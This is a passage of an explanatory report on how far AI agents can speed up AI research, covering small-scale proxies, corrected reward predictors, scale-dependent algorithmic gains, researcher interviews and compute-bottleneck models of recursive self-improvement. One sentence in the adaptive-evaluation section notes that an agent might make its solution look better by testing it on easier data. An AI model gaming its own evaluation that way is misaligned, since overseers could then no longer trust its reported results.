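Karpathy then applied the changes to a model with 24 layers instead of 12. They cut the time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by about 11 per cent. The agent hadn't used the deeper model to choose the changes, so this was a fresh test of them. In a week of earlier work, developers had cut the same training time by about 9 per cent, from 3.04 to 2.76 hours. A second round of autoresearch cut it from 1.8 to 1.65 hours, after Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in a related project.

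The gains therefore held when the model became twice as deep, though both models were tiny by commercial standards. METR counts the result as anecdotal evidence of how much agents can speed up AI research. It finds public challenges especially useful when people have made steady progress on them for some time, because it can then compare the agents' contributions with that progress.

Fortune (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that a swarm of agents could work on any measure that takes little compute to evaluate, or that has a proxy that does, such as training a smaller network. The A-Evolve campaign suggests that the proxy must also keep tracking the target while the agents try to raise the proxy score.

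### Stricter tests as the search narrows

A developer can change proxies during a search. In *Adaptive Proxy Evaluation for Autonomously Improving ML Agents*, Baskaran, Hebbar and colleagues start with a cheap test and switch to more accurate ones as the search narrows to a few good solutions.

A separate program runs the tests, so an agent can't make its solution look better by testing it on easier data. The program might first train each candidate briefly on a small part of the data, which is enough to discard many of the bad ones. It then trains the remaining candidates for longer or on more data, under the same conditions for each.

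In the earlier selection example, choosing among 100 options with a cheap test (correlation 0.5) gained about as much as choosing among 10 with a better test (correlation 0.8). If the better test costs ten times as much per option, these two plans cost the same, as does a third plan that uses the two tests one after the other.

| Plan | Expected gain, standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Cheap test on 100 options | 1.25 |
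| Better test on 10 options | 1.23 |
| Cheap test on 50 options, then better test on the top 5 | about 1.6 |

The two-stage plan gains about 30 per cent more for the same compute, because it runs the more compute-intensive second test only on options that did well on the first. The calculation assumes that the two tests make unrelated errors. If both give higher scores for the same irrelevant feature, such as fast early learning, the second test will correct fewer of the first test's mistakes.

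Baskaran and colleagues tried their system on a machine-learning competition task, predicting the air pressure in a hospital ventilator. In one 12-hour run, it had a lower average error than earlier methods. This is encouraging, but we can't tell from a single run on one task how much the changing tests contributed.

Fable 5.1 used a similar procedure in the Vals compression task without such a system. It screened ideas with tests that needed little compute, tried the better ones on larger inputs, checked that they restored the text exactly, and only then ran them on the full file. It came fourth of 27 on that task.

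### Correcting a predictor with a few real runs

Predicting an experiment's result without running it takes even less compute. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (August 2026) used this approach to train research agents by reinforcement learning. During training, an agent writes many solutions to each machine-learning problem, and every solution normally has to run before the agent can receive a reward. Yang and colleagues instead had a language model read each solution and predict its score.

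Such predictions have both consistent and random errors. The system also actually ran the solutions in about 10 per cent of the groups, and used the results in two ways to correct these errors.

The system first fits a rising curve that converts predicted scores into real ones. If solutions with predicted scores of 0.5 and 0.8 actually score 0.3 and 0.4 on average, the system replaces the predictions with these lower values, which reduces the gap between them from 0.3 to 0.1. It refits the curve as new results arrive, because the agent's solutions change during training and the predictor's errors may change with them.

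The system also gives real results more weight than predictions in each training update:

weight of a group with real results = 1 + (current error / error after warm-up)²

The error here is the typical difference between corrected predictions and real scores. A group with predicted scores has a weight of 1, and a group with real scores has a weight of 2 at the end of the warm-up. If the predictor's error later grows by half, the real group's weight rises to 3.25. With nine predicted groups for every real one, the real group's share of the update would rise from 18 to 27 per cent.

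Yang and colleagues trained agents with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The scores below are the agents' average percentiles on the leaderboards of competitions they hadn't trained on.

| Source of rewards | Chip-hours, 4 billion | Score | Chip-hours, 9 billion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real runs only | 883 | 15.2 | 1,174 | 18.8 |
| Predictions only | 269 | 12.9 | 330 | 16.1 |
| Predictions and real runs, uncorrected | – | 13.5 | – | 16.8 |
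| Predictions and real runs, corrected | 286 | 16.4 | 349 | 21.6 |

The corrected method used less than a third of the compute of real runs for the smaller agent, and a slightly smaller fraction for the larger one. It used about 6 per cent more compute than predictions alone, but raised the scores by 3.5 and 5.5 points. The corrections were essential, because mixing predictions with real results without them did worse than using real runs throughout.

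A curve that always rises can't correct a predictor that ranks solutions wrongly, because it can change the distance between two scores but not their order. If the predictor consistently ranks a bad kind of solution above better ones, only the extra weight on real results can counteract the error.

It also depends on having enough compute to get real results. The solutions here were competition entries, which take far less compute than training a large language model. A developer comparing 100 data sets would need ten full training runs to get real results for 10 per cent of them. The developer could use medium-sized runs instead, but the corrected predictions would then match those runs and could still be wrong about the full-sized one.

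### A 52-fold speed-up and the overall pace

Agents can make large gains on a single task without speeding up AI development overall nearly as much. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported a 52-fold speed-up on one task that involved improving training code. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the overall pace of progress.

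The two findings are compatible, because making one part of a project faster leaves the rest unchanged. If f is the share of the project's time that the part originally took, and s is how many times faster it becomes, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If an agent makes 52 times faster the work that takes up 10 per cent of a project's time, the whole project goes only 1.11 times as fast. To double the overall pace, that work would have to take up 51 per cent of the original time. This calculation assumes that the parts of the project happen one after another and that the speed-up on the test carries over to real work. The real gain could be smaller, because a company has probably already made many of the easy improvements to its main training code.

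Some of the remaining time goes to training runs that an agent can't avoid. Autoresearch gets a result in five minutes, but Shi and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model took weeks to train. They estimate very roughly that an experiment at that scale costs a thousand times as much as one with a model the size of GPT-2. Even if an agent thinks of ideas and writes code faster, it has to wait for these runs to finish unless a quicker proxy can replace them.

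A faster search may not lead to a better final result either. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared agents that kept their memory of earlier tasks with agents that started afresh. They scored every solution on a hidden test and put the results on a common 100-point scale. After a quarter of the time, the agents with memory led by an average of 24 points, but by the deadline their lead had shrunk to 1.2 points.

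## Whether gains found at small scale hold at large scale

The changes that autoresearch found still helped when the model became twice as deep. Developers usually need a change to the architecture or training method to keep helping over a much larger increase in scale, for example from tests of 10¹⁹ FLOP to a full run with 10,000 times as much compute.

### A change that loses in small runs and wins in large ones

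Suppose a team is considering a new design, and the losses of the two designs follow these curves, where x is compute in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP:

current design: L = 1.8 + 1.20 / x^0.10

new design: L = 1.8 + 1.30 / x^0.12

The new design starts with a higher loss, but its loss falls faster. The last column of the table shows how many times more compute the current design would need to match the new one.

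| Compute, FLOP | Loss, current design | Loss, new design | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 3.31 | 3.51 | 0.28 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.00 | 3.10 | 0.45 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.75 | 2.79 | 0.71 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.56 | 2.55 | 1.1 |
| 10²³ | 2.18 | 2.13 | 4.5 |

The curves cross at about 5.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A team that compared the designs only at 10¹⁹ FLOP would reject the new one, although the old design would need 4.5 times the compute to match it in a full run of 10²³ FLOP.

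If the team tested both designs at 10¹⁷, 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, they would see the new design lose all three comparisons, but they would also see its multiplier rise by 58 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute. If that trend continued, the multiplier would pass 1 before 10²⁰ FLOP and reach 4.5 at 10²³. If each measured loss had a typical random error of 0.01, the forecast of 4.5 would typically be off by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, so the team could still be fairly confident that the new design would win.

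This forecast assumes that the team knows the floor of 1.8 and that both curves keep their shape. A direct check at 10²⁰ FLOP would hardly help, because the new design leads there by only 0.009. At 10²¹ FLOP it leads by 0.034, which is easier to tell from noise, but each run at that scale uses 1% of the full run's compute.

### Carrying training settings from small models to large ones

A good design can also appear to fail at scale because the team trained the large model with settings that suited the small one. muTransfer, a method that researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI published in 2022, addresses this problem for the learning rate and several other settings.

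With Adam, a widely used training method, each step changes every parameter by roughly the learning rate. A unit in the network adds up its weighted inputs, and the changes to the weights tend to push the total in the same direction. A unit with 4,096 inputs therefore changes its output about 16 times as much per step as a unit with 256. To compensate, muTransfer makes the learning rate for these weights inversely proportional to the network's width, so a rate of 0.01 at width 256 becomes 0.000625 at width 4,096. It also adjusts the starting parameters and the output layer. The best settings for a narrow model should then be close to the best for a wide one.

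The researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The result beat the published scores for that model, and the tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as the pretraining run. But the theory covers changes in width, and later work found that the best learning rate also falls as training gets longer. The formula that Dial fitted for Marin's largest model lowers the rate as either width or training length increases.

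In 2023, Wortsman and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that two instabilities that had disrupted large training runs also appear in small models when the learning rate is high enough. In one, the scores that determine how much each token attends to the others grow too large. In the other, the model's raw outputs drift away from sensible values. The known remedies also worked in the small models, so a team could test them without a large run. The researchers could also predict an instability before it occurred by tracking how the attention scores grew with model size.

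They also tested muTransfer's rules, which kept the best learning rate steady across model sizes but didn't make training more tolerant of a rate that was too high. A developer also needs to know what kind of fault to look for. The Marin team found one that appeared only in very long training, and a small model trained briefly at a high learning rate might never have shown it.

### How much past progress depended on scale

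*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better methods reduced the compute needed to reach a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find out which methods were responsible, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without well-known improvements and measured each improvement's compute multiplier (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025).

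Most of the improvements had multipliers below 2. The main exception was the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. It replaced the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. In the smallest comparison, a modern Transformer had a multiplier of 7.9 over an LSTM. The multiplier rose to 29 when Gundlach and colleagues set a lower target loss, which takes more compute to reach. By contrast, improvements to the Transformer since 2017 gave about the same saving at every size tested.

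Extrapolating these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gave the following multipliers:

| Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between parameters and training text | 3.7 |
| Changes that help equally at every size | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

The gains from the first two changes depend on scale and make up 88 per cent of the total, measured logarithmically. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the changes together might be worth only a factor of 20. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady supply of new methods may therefore have come from a few old ones, whose benefit grew as developers trained larger models.

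For the same reason, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. Their efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers of the same compute, because the study assumes that mixture-of-experts models are always twice as efficient as ordinary ones.

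The 2024 study also looked for methods that make the loss curve steeper, and found the effect negligible. But it relied on published models, which tend to use more compute every year, so a steeper curve is hard to distinguish from a series of new methods. The controlled comparison is better evidence that the curves differ, but much weaker evidence of how large the difference is at full size, because its largest models had only 29 million parameters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. Developers also know less about how to tune large LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap.

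Some of the remaining progress probably came from better data, which Gundlach and colleagues didn't test. They may also have underestimated the gain from mixture-of-experts. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two estimates of the multiplier: 7 at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP in another. Despite their different estimates, both studies found that the gain grows with compute.

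### Large advances from tiny experiments

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) argues that the improvements that help most at large scale also need the most compute to find and validate. His team's paper, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), classifies past advances by whether their benefit depends on compute. In its experiments, the compute-dependent advances did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse, while the others helped at every size.

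Critics reply that researchers first demonstrated the paper's three largest advances in tiny experiments. These advances were the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while generating text. Each experiment used about 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a ten-millionth of the compute for a frontier run. The critics add that multi-query attention was the only compute-dependent advance in the experiments, and that the experiments measured loss, which multi-query attention isn't meant to improve.

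The critics mainly argue that small runs can predict a change's effect in a large model even if the change doesn't work equally well in a small one. In the invented example, the new design loses every small comparison, but those comparisons still predict that it will win at large scale. The Transformer is an easier case, because it won even in the smallest runs and its lead grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues' trend gives it a multiplier of 77 at 2017 compute levels, fairly close to the 2024 study's estimate of 60. Neither estimate comes from training an LSTM and a Transformer side by side at that size.

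Prediction fails when the small runs contain no trend to extend, as in reinforcement learning on problems that are too hard for the small model. If a model the size of GPT-2 gets every attempt wrong, a good training method looks exactly like a useless one. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would have been a waste of time on such a model, even though researchers could have come up with the idea while working at that scale.

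According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, said that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Developers notice these failures because they test promising ideas in larger runs. They seldom find out when an idea that did badly in small runs would have worked in large ones, because they have no reason to scale it up. The methods that succeeded therefore don't show how many good ideas developers dropped after small tests.

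### What researchers said in interviews

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each employee while the supply of compute kept growing at its usual rate. Most named the time needed to run experiments as the main limit on progress.

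The interviewers then asked how much faster experiments would go if the AI researchers ran them at a smaller scale wherever possible.

| Researcher | Speed-up from smaller experiments | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10 years' progress in 4 or 5 |
| 2 | More than from fixing all bugs, which would give 1.5 to 2 times | 5 years' progress in 1.5 |
| 3 | 10 times | 60 years' progress in 3 |
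| 4 | "Massively speeds things up" | 10 years' progress in 3 or 4 |
| 5 | 15 to 20% | 10 years' progress in 1 or 2 |

The answers range from almost no benefit to a tenfold speed-up. Researcher 5 expected little benefit from smaller experiments but still thought progress would be five to ten times faster, so a high overall forecast didn't always depend on better proxies.

Some of the disagreement was about what small experiments can reveal. The researchers said that teams already run many of them and are usually limited by the time it takes to write the code, so faster coding would allow many more. One warned that this would help little if the results didn't carry over to larger models, and gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. Choosing the smallest scale that still gives useful information would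 partly solve the problem.

In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), one of the eight researchers Epoch AI interviewed said that frontier research includes finding training methods that work on large models but never worked on small ones. The researcher considered this hard to automate because AI has few examples to learn from.

Thirteen people are too few to establish what most researchers believe. Forethought also found its five interviewees through personal contacts and thinks they represent people who expect fairly rapid progress. All the interviews took place before AI agents could run long series of experiments by themselves, so the answers about automation were guesses.

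### Whether a shortage of experiments would limit automated research

Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, asks whether automated researchers could keep speeding up AI progress without more chips. He considers the need for experiments the best objection, and examines it with a formula from economics:

pace = (½Lᵠ + ½Kᵠ)^(1/q)

L is research labour and K is compute, both set to 1 at today's level. The constant q describes how easily one can replace the other. If q is negative and compute stays fixed, no amount of labour can raise the pace above 2^(−1/q).

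| q | Highest possible pace | Pace with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 32 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 10 |
| −0.4 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 |

Epoch AI used −0.4, an estimate from American manufacturing, to argue that a lack of compute would soon stop the acceleration. Davidson thinks the value for AI research is between −0.2 and 0. The estimates from industry cover only modest changes in the ratio of workers to equipment and describe adding more workers rather than smarter or faster ones. Factories also have no equivalent of testing an idea in a smaller experiment.

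He adds that researchers need experiments, not compute as such. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. A sceptic could answer that only near-frontier experiments matter, such as those that use 1 per cent of the compute for the largest training run. More efficient algorithms wouldn't increase their number, which is

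number of near-frontier experiments = 100 × total compute / compute for the largest run

Davidson gives two reasons why the need for near-frontier experiments may not be a hard limit on algorithmic progress. First, researchers might learn to extrapolate from ever smaller fractions of a full run. Second, algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, which reduced the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run.

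One objection in the discussion of his post is that the world's total supply is the wrong measure. A company that raises its spending on each model from $1 million to $100 million can still run 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the size of the full run, for another $50 million. If leading companies have done this, progress could have stayed steady even if near-frontier experiments are essential. Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI implies that the research compute it didn't use for final training runs in 2024 would have been enough for about 940 experiments at 1 per cent of those runs' combined size, if OpenAI had used it for nothing else.

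Another commenter objected to the formula itself. Compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labour has grown by only three or four. If neither could easily replace the other, the extra compute should be nearly worthless by now, but companies still want more. This supports Davidson's view that q is close to zero. It is weaker evidence against the sceptic's version, because the number of near-frontier experiments has changed far less than total compute.

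The two sides therefore disagree about how quickly a proxy loses its value as it gets smaller. Suppose a company has enough compute for either ten experiments at 1 per cent of full size or 1,000 at 0.01 per cent. In the normal-distribution model used earlier, choosing the top scorer of ten options gains 1.23 standard deviations if the larger experiments have a correlation of 0.8 with the final result. Choosing the top scorer of 1,000 gains more than that as long as the smaller experiments have a correlation above 0.38. Davidson's argument holds only if the correlation stays above such a threshold, and the sceptic's only if it falls below. The company would also need 1,000 good ideas to test. A human team may not be able to think of that many, but a large number of AI researchers might, so reliable small proxies would make automated labour much more valuable.

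An automated company could also aim for a smaller model, so that its experiments were closer to the target's size. It would then give up some of the gains that appear only at large scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use an extreme case to show how such gains could limit research on fixed compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further, to 1,000, adds nothing until T also grows.

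They also suggest why this limit may look more severe in past experience than it is. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would pay off in larger runs. They had little reason to look for methods suited to much larger runs than they could afford, and couldn't have tested them. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips might instead look for ways to get more out of small runs, as university teams already do.

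There is little direct evidence about how well labour can replace experiments. An attempt to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute was inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In a note on the paper, METR lists a shortage of experiments as one of several possible limits and doesn't consider the evidence for any of them overwhelming. Epoch AI proposes using much larger models to repeat comparisons like those of Gundlach and colleagues, and studying how progress changes when researchers run short of compute.
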